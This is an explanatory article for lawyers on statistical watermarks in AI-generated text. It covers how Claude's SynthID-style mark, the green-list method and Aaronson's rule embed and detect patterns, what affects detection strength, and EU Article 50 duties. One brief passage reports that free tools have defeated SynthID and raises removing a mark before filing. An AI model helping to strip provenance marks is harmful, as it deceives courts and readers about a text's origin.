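# Watermarks in AI-generated text: how they are removed, and how far lawyers can rely on them

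## What a text watermark is and why lawyers meet it

A text watermark is a pattern in the words an AI system picks as it writes. Readers cannot see it, and a computer program can find it only with the key, a secret number that determined the pattern. Some unmarked text will fit the pattern fairly well by chance, so a test can give only a probability. Engineers therefore call it a statistical watermark.

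In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, announced such a watermark for Claude's text worldwide. It did so because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in machine-readable form, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company has no durable way yet to limit the mark to one region. Lawyers who use Claude in Ohio or Ontario therefore get watermarked text too. Litchfield's *Invisible Ink* (2026) presented the watermark to Canadian lawyers as part of a familiar trend in which foreign institutions shape how Canada governs AI while domestic regulation has largely stalled.

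### How a language model writes

A language model such as Claude writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's GPT had about 100,000 of them in 2022, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Each token has a number, and the model works only with the numbers. In the slides of *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026), for example, "The capital of Germany is" becomes 785, 6722, 315, 9856, 374. A token is about three-quarters of a word in ordinary English, according to a rule of thumb used in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

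The model uses all the text so far to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A much simpler piece of software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

Anthropic's example is the sentence "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" and will almost certainly not be "sugary". Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "overcast" 45%, "grey" 40% and all other words 15%. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.45 yields "overcast", one from there to 0.85 yields "grey", and a higher one yields another word. If the model receives the same request again, the random number will differ, so the word may differ too. Once it does, the two texts diverge, because each word changes the probabilities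 for the ones that follow. This is why two associates who type the same instruction get different drafts.

At some positions in a text, only one word fits, so there is no room for a random draw. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which only "Mathematica" can follow. The amount of real choice at a position is called entropy. A legal brief has many low-entropy passages, such as quoted statutes, citations and the names of the parties. A sentence explaining why a precedent does not apply has much higher entropy, because a competent writer could phrase it in dozens of ways.

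### What the watermark changes

The random number can ordinarily come from any generator, but to add a watermark, the software calculates it from the key and the last few tokens of the text. The numbers look just as random to anyone without the key. Anyone with the key can recalculate them later from a finished text and check whether its words are the ones those numbers would have favoured.

Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at some far-off digit, instead of rolling dice. The game is no different for the players, but someone who knows pi and later sees the full list of moves can work out where they came from.

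Under this scheme, the draw may produce "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in another, depending on the words just before, so the watermark doesn't make Claude use "overcast" more often overall. A single word that fits the key is very weak evidence of a watermark, since it could easily have come up anyway. The evidence builds up over many draws, and Aaronson reported in 2022 that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

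The watermark consists of the words themselves, so a secretary who retyped a marked page from a printout would reproduce the mark. It adds no characters or tokens to the text and, Anthropic says, no information about the user, the organisation or the chat.

The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) disputes that this is harmless. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, he called it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any clarity or meaning to hide clues about where a text came from. Lawyers may sympathise, because they often argue over single words. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, replied that there was never an original text for the watermark to spoil. The model's output was always one draw from an enormous number of possible texts, nearly all of them about equally good, and the watermark only determines which one.

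Aaronson's argument is stronger, although some watermarking methods do raise the probability of secretly selected words. A reader commenting under Aaronson's post suggested that Gruber had assumed all watermarks work this way. Anthropic says Claude's watermark changes only the source of the randomness. It also cites a test by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which gave watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini models and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are a crude measure of legal drafting, and a lawyer still has to check the draft's wording, as with any machine-generated draft.

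### Four signals that people confuse

Anthropic's first announcement left out how the mark worked, and Gruber guessed at invisible characters. That was a sensible guess, and wrong. Four different things go by the name of "AI watermark" or "AI detection" in ordinary conversation:

- A statistical watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, which only someone with the key (or with access to a key-holder's detector) can test for.
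- Hidden characters are codes that display as nothing on the screen and sit between the visible letters, where any program that lists the raw characters will reveal them.
- File metadata is information that a file carries alongside its contents, and the important kind here is the Content Credential, a signed note under an industry standard called C2PA that records which tool made or processed the file.
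- A classifier score is an estimate that software such as Pangram or GPTZero calculates from the style of a text, without any key.

Copying and pasting affects these methods differently. When a lawyer copies a paragraph from Claude into a Word document, a statistical watermark is copied with it. Hidden characters, had there been any, would usually be copied too, but a simple clean-up program can delete them. A Content Credential stays with the original file, if there was one, and the formats Anthropic gives as examples are image formats. Copying doesn't affect a classifier, because it relies only on how the prose sounds. Anthropic mentions two signs of AI prose, frequent use of the word "quietly" and sentences of the type "this isn't X, it's Y", but people write like that too.

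The signals also fail in different ways. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) argues for signed metadata because a cryptographic signature produces no false positives, whereas even a watermark with a low error rate will wrongly flag many texts once people test enough of them. But Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, notes that signed metadata fits only into richer file formats and is easy to remove.

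A lawyer therefore cannot use evidence about one signal as evidence about another. A high GPTZero score, for example, does not show that a text carries Claude's watermark. A tool that deletes hidden characters does not remove that watermark, even if it is advertised as doing so.

Puccetti's study also covers logging, in which the provider keeps a record of what its model wrote and checks disputed texts against it. Aaronson considered this in 2022 and saw a privacy problem, because it is hard to answer questions about one text without possibly revealing how other people have used the model.

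### From a proposal in 2022 to Claude in 2026

Aaronson worked out the scheme in the autumn of 2022, while at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. As far as Aaronson knows, it was the first proposal to watermark the output of a large language model. It was meant to make it harder to pass off machine text as human, whether in student essays, mass propaganda or forgeries that imitate someone's style to incriminate them. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a working prototype, and Aaronson expressed hope in a talk that November that future GPT releases would include it.

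OpenAI did not release it. A survey the company commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Willison (2024). But almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*.

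In August 2024 OpenAI confirmed that it had a text watermark and was still considering it. It said it worried that anyone could defeat the mark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that the mark might stigmatise people who use AI because English is not their first language. Aaronson, however, remembers the leadership worrying mostly about losing customers to a competitor that did not watermark. Both accounts could be true, but the commercial worry better explains what happened next, because a company that fears being the only one to watermark has less to fear once a law applies to its competitors too.

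Google began watermarking text without such a law. Google DeepMind published its method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. Aaronson writes that DeepMind deployed it in all of Gemini's text models but heavily restricted who could test for the mark. Google also released the text-watermarking software as open source (InfoQ, 2026), so anybody can study the method, though not with Google's key.

In July 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the roughly 190 signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary text on how to meet the marking duty in Article 50. Anthropic published its plans for marking Claude's text in the second week of August. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that the news came in a help-centre update, without a product announcement, and took that as a sign that the company regarded the mark as compliance work. After several days of speculation,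 Anthropic published a fuller explanation on 14 August, in which it described Claude's method as a version of SynthID-Text and credited Aaronson's 2022 proposal as the start of this family of methods.

OpenAI reversed course on 5 October 2026, when its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) described its own text watermark. Rijo reports that ChatGPT users in the EU were to get the watermark by default within weeks, and that business customers using OpenAI's programming interface could turn it on anywhere in the world.

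### A brief before a judge who asks about AI

Many lawyers will encounter Claude's watermark without opening Claude. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, an August 2026 note from the law firm Holland & Hart, cites a warning from Mauro Messias, an attorney and engineer, that the legal AI products Harvey and Legora both use Claude. The model produces the watermark, so it is present whichever product the lawyer uses. There is no visible label, and Barnes & Thornburg add that users cannot turn the watermark off.

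Suppose a lawyer files a brief of 3,000 words, or about 4,000 tokens, with a judge who requires the parties to disclose any use of AI. The lawyer wrote 2,000 of the words, covering the facts and the main argument. The other 1,000, which distinguish the cases that the opposing side relies on, came from a legal drafting product that runs on Claude. The lawyer pasted them in and changed a few sentences. According to Holland & Hart, some judges require disclosure, some require a certificate that a person has verified the AI's work, and some rely on Rule 11, the existing federal rule on what a lawyer certifies by signing a filing.

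The lawyer's own 2,000 words in the brief are not watermarked unless the lawyer also used the product to polish them, since Claude would then have chosen some of the words. The other 1,000 may well be watermarked, depending on which model the product used and how much choice of wording the model had in that passage.

Nobody can detect the watermark by reading the text. Testing for it requires Anthropic's key, which neither the judge nor opposing counsel has, so they can check a text only if Anthropic lets them use its detector.

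If someone runs the test and it comes back positive, the parties will argue over what the result proves. Anthropic concedes that the watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Holland & Hart likewise says the mark signals processing, not authorship. A brief that a lawyer wrote alone and sent to Claude for a grammar check could carry the same kind of mark as one that Claude drafted entirely, though Anthropic expects a light proofread to leave too few of Claude's words for a test to detect the mark.

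The lawyer might also consider removing the watermark before filing. Alex Cui, a co-founder of GPTZero, says that free tools have already got around SynthID, in tests that did not include Claude's version. Even if such a tool worked perfectly on this brief, whether a lawyer may use it on a document going to a judge who has asked about AI would still be a question of professional duty.

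## How the mark is written into text and read back

Testing the lawyer's brief for a watermark would mean repeating the keyed calculation that picked its words. Researchers have published several versions of this calculation. Claude's version comes from the SynthID-Text family, in which candidate words compete in a small tournament. The green-list method is older and easier to follow, and a reader who understands its arithmetic can follow most of what an expert is likely to say about the other methods.

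### Green and red words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes software that splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half before every token. The software determines each split by putting the preceding token and the key through a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. A word that is green in one sentence may therefore be red in the next.

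In the strict form of the method, the model may use only green tokens. People who don't know the lists will pick a green token about half the time, so the chance that they write 16 tokens without any red ones is 1 in 65,536 (2^16). But the strict form ruins some sentences. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but half the time it would be on the red list and the model couldn't use it.

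The softer form, which is the one people usually mean, gives green tokens a bonus. A model produces a raw score for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, the software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the raw score of every green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ. Kirchenbauer and colleagues often used δ = 2, which makes the multiplier about 7.4. The bonus has less effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the chance of the green one rises from 50% to 88%. If "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99.9%, its probability is still at least 99.3% after the bonus is applied.

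### Counting the green words

The detector doesn't need the model or the user's instruction. It uses the key to rebuild the lists for each position, counts the green tokens (G) among all the tokens (n), and calculates

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here n/2 is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and √(n/4) is the standard deviation, or how far the count typically differs from n/2 by chance. A z of 3 means the count is three standard deviations above n/2.

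Suppose that 62% of the tokens in a text are green:

| Text | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens counted | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 62% green | 100 | 124 | 3.4 |
| 50 tokens, 62% green | 25 | 31 | 1.7 |
| 200 tokens, but a real choice at only 40 of them | 100 | about 105 | 0.7 |

In the last row, 62% of the 40 open positions are green, which is about 25 tokens. The other 160 tokens would have been the same without a watermark, so about 80 of them are green by chance. About one unmarked text in 3,000 would reach a z of 3.4, about one in 22 would reach 1.7, and about one in four would reach 0.7.

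Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark only when z is above 4, which by their formula wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. None of the texts in the table scores that high. At 62% green, a text needs about 280 tokens to reach the threshold. If only one position in five offers a choice, it needs 25 times as many, about 7,000, and the whole brief has only 4,000.

The formula also assumes that every token is a separate piece of evidence, which isn't true when text repeats itself. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human author who repeats the name often will accumulate green tokens by accident. A contract that names the same company on every page has the same problem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore count each repeated phrase only once. Even so, the z-score is an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that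 it gives more false positives than the formula implies.

### Aaronson's rule

The green-list bonus changes the model's probabilities. Aaronson's method, which he explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), keeps them unchanged. Each candidate token has a probability p from the model and a number r between 0 and 1, which the software calculates from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself. The software picks the token with the highest r^(1/p).

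The law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore published an example for lawyers, Cravath's *Watermarking of AI-Generated Text* (2023). The text so far is "I went to the library before it", and the model has five candidates for the next word:

| Word | p (from the model) | r (from the key) | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| rained | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| opened | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
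| was | 0.10 | 0.2 | almost 0 |
| snowed | 0.05 | 0.4 | almost 0 |

"Rained" wins, although "closed" was more probable. An unlikely word has a large exponent, which pushes its value towards zero, so it can win only if its r is very close to 1.

After other words the r values would be different, and over many contexts "closed" would win in 40% of cases, "rained" in 30%, and so on. This is because the token with the highest r^(1/p) also has the lowest −ln(r)/p. When r is random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates here are the model's probabilities, which add up to 1, so each token's share is p.

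A tester has the finished text but usually not the prompt, so can't recover the p values. Computing the r values takes only the text and the key. The detector adds up ln(1/(1−r)) for all the tokens. "Rained" contributes 2.30, where "closed" would have contributed 0.36. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives the proof that a watermark raises the expected total by at least 0.64 times the text's entropy, so the guaranteed increase is zero when the entropy is zero.

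Aaronson also proved that the number of tokens required for a test is inversely proportional to the square of the average entropy, so text with half the entropy must be four times as long. The green-list example followed the same pattern.

Under this rule, a model using a single key always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and Sander and colleagues point out that a repeated phrase can trap the model in a loop.

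### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues described in the *Nature* paper *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), keeps some ordinary randomness in the choice of words. The software hashes the key with the last four tokens and uses the result to give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. It then draws the contestants at random according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. The contestants meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score for that round advances, with ties settled by a coin toss.

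Take the sentence "This reading of the statute is", and suppose the model gives "wrong" 50%, "mistaken" 30% and "untenable" 20%. A tournament with three rounds needs eight contestants. Say the draw produces "wrong" four times and the other two words twice each. The key and the four tokens "of the statute is" give these scores:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
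| mistaken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| untenable | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first round has four matches. "Mistaken" beats "wrong", "untenable" beats "wrong", and two copies of "wrong" meet, so "wrong" advances. In the fourth match, "mistaken" and "untenable" both have a 1, and "mistaken" wins the coin toss. In the second round, "wrong" beats one copy of "mistaken" by 1 to 0, while the other copy ties with "untenable" and wins the toss. In the final, "mistaken" beats "wrong" by 1 to 0, and the software adds "mistaken" to the text.

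The detector later recalculates the scores of "mistaken" in this position, finds 1, 0 and 1, does the same for every other token, and averages the results. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), unmarked text averages one half and marked text averages more. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which give more evidence per token than three, although each round uses up some of the available choice and the later ones add less. Thirty rounds would formally require more than a billion contestants, but software can calculate each round's effect on the probabilities without drawing them all.

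"Wrong" was the most likely word, but it lost. Over many contexts, it would still win half the time, because the key is equally likely to favor either word in a pair. This holds only for matches between two contestants. With three, a word that fills two of the three places would win 58% of its matches, when it should win 67%. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option, which makes the mark easier to detect but somewhat reduces quality. They call that version distortionary and the two-contestant version non-distortionary.

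If the last four tokens have already occurred in the same order earlier in a response, the software draws the next token in the ordinary way, without a tournament, because the same scores would otherwise favor the same word each time. In a lease that Claude drafts in a single response, "the Tenant shall not" may occur 30 times, but only the word after the first occurrence can carry the mark.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many preceding tokens Claude's version uses or how it handles repetition. Desyatirikov looked for the pattern from outside by having Claude models write a 40-digit number, in which only the last digit changed, and then choose one of four fruits. On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked, the share of answers with the fruit the model chose most often varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit. On two models that were still unmarked, it varied by 7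 and 12 points. After Anthropic began marking one of them, Sonnet 5, that model's variation rose from 12 points to 47, and its choices followed much the same pattern as Fable's.

Scores calculated from a key and the preceding tokens would produce this pattern. But the other model, Haiku 4.5, showed no sign of a watermark even after Anthropic listed it as marked, and an unmarked open model produced a shift as large as Fable's. Fable also refused many requests, so the planned test was formally inconclusive. Desyatirikov considers a keyed watermark the most plausible explanation, and the change in Sonnet 5 is good evidence for it.

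### Quotations, boilerplate and argument

All three methods need places where the model can choose between words, and legal documents offer these very unevenly. *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability* (2025) separates two reasons why a word may be predictable: the meaning fixes it, as with a proper noun, or the grammar requires it. Grammar constrains legal writing about as much as any other writing, but legal writing contains unusually many fixed names. The law firm Cravath gives its own name as an example, since a model that has written "Cravath, Swaine" has to continue with "Moore". Docket numbers and defined terms limit the model's choice in the same way.

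An accurate quotation from a statute has the same words whether Claude, a paralegal or the legislature's website supplied it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the marked texts their detector missed were typically passages the model had memorised and reproduced.

Boilerplate probably leaves a little more room for the mark. A model may have seen many forms of severability clause and have some choice about which to begin, but after the first few words the rest of the clause is nearly fixed. Terms of art are similar, because only "evidence" can follow "preponderance of the".

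Argument leaves the most freedom in word choice, so the best place to look for Claude's watermark in the lawyer's brief is the paragraphs that distinguish the other side's cases, with the quotations removed.

The result also depends on how much of the brief is tested. Suppose that Claude's 1,000 words, about 1,333 tokens, contain 80 more green tokens than chance would give. (The green-list count is easier to work by hand, and the principle is the same for SynthID-Text.) Tested alone, these words have a z of 4.4. If the tester submits the whole brief, the same 80 extra tokens are spread over 4,000, and z drops to 2.5. With a threshold of 4, the test would detect the watermark in the passage but miss it in the whole brief.

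*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) describes how to look for the possibly scattered parts of an edited text that still carry the watermark. Sander and colleagues search a document for marked stretches and give more weight to tokens where the model had more choice. They use a second model to estimate how much choice it had.

The strength of a mark also depends on the model and its settings. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for a mark. Temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's choices are, also changes the entropy. Two legal products that run the same model at different temperatures could therefore produce marks of different strength.

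Nobody seems to have measured any of this on briefs or contracts. The closest test on highly constrained text uses computer code, which *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of text that is particularly hard to watermark. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) had two open models solve programming problems with and without SynthID-Text. Between 25% and 31% of the answers were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, and detection was barely better than chance. Detection should work far better on freely worded legal argument, though it may not on a table of authorities.

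### Proofreading and translation

When Anthropic announced its watermarking plans, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications staff who used Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could add an AI watermark to them. The risk is real for translation but much smaller for proofreading.

A model told to correct only a document's grammar leaves little of the mark in the text, even if it returns the full document and so writes every token again. The instruction makes the author's own word almost certain at nearly every position. All the contestants in the tournament are then copies of that word, so it wins whatever its scores are. A choice can arise only at the corrections, and often not even there, because a misspelling such as "recieve" has only one correct form.

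A translation has to keep the meaning of the original, but its wording can vary. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word. Names, citations and official terms leave little choice of wording, but the sentences around them allow about as much as any other prose.

If 62% of the freely chosen tokens are again green, the green-list formula gives an expected z of 0.2 for a proofread document of 2,000 words (about 2,700 tokens) with 40 open choices. No one could tell that score from chance. For a translation of the same length with a choice at half its positions, the expected z is 6.2.

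If a lawyer has Claude translate a witness's French statement into English, the translation may get the same result on a watermark test as text Claude composed, although all the testimony is the witness's own.

Lawyers who ask Claude to proofread a draft often want it tightened or made to flow better. Claude may then rewrite half the sentences, and the words it chooses will carry the mark. Gruber read Anthropic's explanation to mean that any proofreading with Claude now risks a flag on the whole text. That overstates the risk when Claude only corrects spelling and commas, but it is closer to the truth when Claude rewrites sentences.

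### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

Most of the evidence on quality comes from the 2024 *Nature* paper. In the live Gemini test, which covered about 20 million responses, the watermarked model did better by 0.01% on thumbs-up ratings and 0.02% on thumbs-down ratings, but neither difference was significant. Dathathri and colleagues also asked human raters to compare marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 everyday questions side by side, using Gemma 7B, a small open model, to generate the answers. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

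In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its internal testing had found no impact from the mark on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gave no figures. Anthropic also says on its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that the mark does not change the meaning or quality of a response.

Nemecek and colleagues independently tested the method on two open models, but not on Claude. They asked each model 500 open-ended questions and compared three answers to each: one with the watermark, one without it from the same random starting point, and one without it from a different starting point. The third answer showed how much answers vary without a watermark. The watermark changed perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model, by 0.3% on both models, while changing the starting point moved it by 1.5% on one of them. An AI judge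 that compared the answers without knowing which were watermarked preferred the watermarked ones 50.1% of the time on one model and 51.5% on the other. The exception was code, where one model's share of correct programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, though the other's did not fall.

Gruber objects that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close, but a careful writer would have a reason to choose one of them. He also thinks the Gemini ratings are worthless as evidence, since no one clicks thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been slightly better. That criticism of the ratings is fair. The side-by-side comparison partly answers it because those raters saw both versions, but they were judging explanations for a general audience.

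Gruber then argues that a watermark must make text worse by definition, because it sometimes promotes a worse word over the best one. That is correct for the green-list bonus but not for the two-contestant tournament. In the example, "mistaken" beat "wrong", but without a watermark the software would also have passed over "wrong" half the time. Removing the watermark would not guarantee the best word at every position, because the software would still draw words at random.

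The guarantee covers only a single response. Nemecek and colleagues explain that with a fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike. The ratings would not detect this drawback. Dathathri and colleagues accept some loss of variety in their own configuration. A lawyer who asks for five versions of an indemnity clause may get five that are slightly more alike than they would be without the watermark.

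It is unknown whether Claude uses the non-distortionary version. Anthropic's statement that only the source of the randomness changes fits only that version, but Nemecek and colleagues stress that nobody outside the company can check.

The watermark's effect on quality is less certain for legal drafting, because no published test has covered it. "Best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" would look interchangeable to many raters, but parties have litigated over the difference. In theory, the watermark should not change how often each phrase appears. If the model gives "best" a 40% chance, about four in ten drafts will say "best" with or without a watermark. Practising lawyers could test this by comparing matched drafts from Claude, half of them unmarked. Only Anthropic can produce the unmarked drafts, which according to Nemecek and colleagues would require only a configuration change.

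## Finding out whether a document could be marked, and who can test it

A lawyer who suspects that Claude wrote part of an opponent's brief cannot test it for a watermark without Anthropic's help. But the lawyer can often find out whether the text could contain one. That depends on which model wrote the text, when, with what settings and in which product.

### Checking the model, date, settings and product

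On 3 December 2026 the support page on which Anthropic lists its marked models had 19 entries, all with a text watermark:

| Claude models | Text watermark |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | Yes |
| Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6; Haiku 4.5 | Yes, but possibly unreliable if someone changed the sampling settings |

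Earlier descriptions of this list are out of date. In August, Search Engine Journal noted that the page named no marked model, and other articles from August and September name only two.

The list shows which models Anthropic marks now, but not when it started marking each one. Models launched on or after 2 August 2026 were marked from launch, and Anthropic added the watermark to older models later. Desyatirikov found Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 listed as unmarked on 23 September and as marked by 8 November. A paragraph that Sonnet 5 wrote in mid-September should therefore have no watermark, even if the lawyer filed it in December. Anything Claude wrote before August should have none either. An archived copy of the support page from around the drafting date is better evidence than the current page, and a firm that expects a dispute would benefit from saving one.

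The sampling settings are temperature, top_p and top_k. The last two limit the draw to the most likely tokens. Most chat users never see these settings, but a company that builds a product on Claude may be able to change them. For example, a legal vendor might lower the temperature so that the same request produces similar drafts. Anthropic warns that, for the six models in the second row, text produced with changed settings may not reliably carry the watermark.

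The choice of product matters less because the model itself adds the watermark, as BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains. A legal drafting product sends the lawyer's request to Claude and gets back sentences whose word choices already carry the mark. For nearly every listed model, this is also true when the vendor reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

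However, a vendor may use models from several companies and switch between them, so the product's name isn't enough to tell whether a passage was marked. Whoever needs to know should ask the vendor for the exact model, the date and the settings. Take the 1,000 words in the brief that came from a product running on Claude. If the vendor's logs show Opus 5.5 on 1 December, the passage was almost certainly marked when the lawyer received it. If they show Haiku 4.5 with a lowered temperature, it may not have been. If the vendor had quietly switched to a GPT model that week, there would be no Anthropic watermark to detect, and the lawyer would need to know what OpenAI was marking at the time.

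### ChatGPT, Gemini and other models

OpenAI marks much less text than Anthropic does. Rijo reports that, by default, OpenAI applies its watermark, textGrain, only for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. A brief drafted with ChatGPT in Chicago is therefore probably unmarked, but one drafted in Dublin could be marked. A legal product built on a GPT model adds no watermark unless the vendor has chosen to add one. OpenAI gave no exact dates for the EU rollout, so for a document from October or November, someone would have to ask the company whether the rollout had reached the account used to draft it.

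Google has watermarked text from Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to Nemecek and colleagues. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports more broadly that Google marks most of its AI-generated text. But The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* reported in August 2026 that Google had not yet introduced text marking for the European rules. These accounts are compatible if Google was marking Gemini's chat answers but not yet everything that Article 50 covers. A Gemini document from 2024 or later may therefore carry a watermark, and a lawyer should ask Google about the particular product.

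Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to marking, but their signatures don't show which of their models are marked today. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta's researchers, lists the company's own method, TextSeal, among the watermarks in production systems. Models that anyone can download and run are likely to remain a gap, because whoever runs one decides whether to add a watermark. The Next Web considers a marking duty close to unenforceable for these models.

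Google and OpenAI both have public verification tools, but a lawyer can't count on either to check a brief. OpenAI's tool, described in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), checks images and audio. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October, and *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a detector for images and videos.

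### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark the audio, images, video and text their AI systems produce, and to make this output detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, these duties also apply to providers outside the EU if people use the output inside it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

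The marking has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. The Commission treats source code, very short strings of characters and output that only machines read as outside the marking duty, and it allows a narrow exemption for some business-to-business and industrial uses. There is also an exception for standard editing assistance that does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026, *Watermarking*).

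Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers until 2 December to make systems already on the market comply with the marking duty. This transition period probably explains why Anthropic's list filled up during the autumn and had no unmarked models left on 3 December.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may rely on the developer's built-in marking but remains responsible for its own compliance with the marking duty, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Anthropic likewise tells companies that build on Claude to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires. A legal vendor that sells in the EU therefore has a reason to know which of its models mark their text, and its customers can reasonably expect it to tell them.

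The article doesn't prescribe a method, but the Code of Practice sets out the details for companies that sign it. Delbianco and colleagues point out that signing neither proves compliance nor creates a legal presumption of it. Companies still have a strong incentive to sign, because those that don't must show by other means that their marking is adequate and may face more requests for information from the authorities.

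For most kinds of content, the Code expects both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text can't reliably hold metadata, so signatories must add only an imperceptible watermark to texts of more than 200 tokens (about 150 words). A test may need far more text than that. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, a text of about 200 tokens could be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing.

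Signatories must also provide detectors. They may restrict access to text detectors where weak results could mislead people, but only until detection becomes reliable enough. While access is restricted, verified experts with a legitimate need must have useful access. Results must be available as digitally signed downloads.

The Code also requires detection to be interoperable by 2 February 2027. Someone who doesn't know which AI wrote a document now has to approach each company separately, because Anthropic's key can find only Claude's watermark. Interoperable detection should shorten that search, although access may remain restricted.

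### Does marking edited text go too far?

Article 50(2) does not require a watermark when Claude corrects the grammar of a lawyer's own draft. The Commission gives grammar correction as an example of standard editing. Anthropic marks Claude's output anyway, with a model-level watermark that applies to both minor corrections and full drafts. The Next Web describes this as a conflict between the rule and how the company complies with it. Some users fear that readers will think a machine wrote the users' own text because Claude polished it, and they argue that the law does not require this marking.

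Edwards (2026), an honorary professor at Glasgow University, defends Anthropic in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*. Edwards points out that the exception removes the requirement to watermark standard editing but does not forbid providers from adding a watermark. Edwards argues that Article 50(2) would be nearly useless if providers could mark only text written entirely by machine, because its purpose is to alert readers that a text may be "artificially generated or manipulated", not to tell them who wrote it.

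Edwards has the better reading of the law, because an exception to the duty to mark text doesn't prohibit marking it. The overreach is also smaller in practice than it looks, because a document that Claude has only proofread rarely contains enough of Claude's words to test positive. The users' complaint is stronger when Claude smooths a lawyer's prose and leaves a detectable mark on an argument that is entirely the lawyer's. But rewriting on that scale may well go beyond standard editing, in which case Article 50(2) would require the mark. To follow the exception exactly, Anthropic would have to sort requests into editing and drafting before the model answered, and many of lawyers' requests involve both.

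### California's AI Transparency Act

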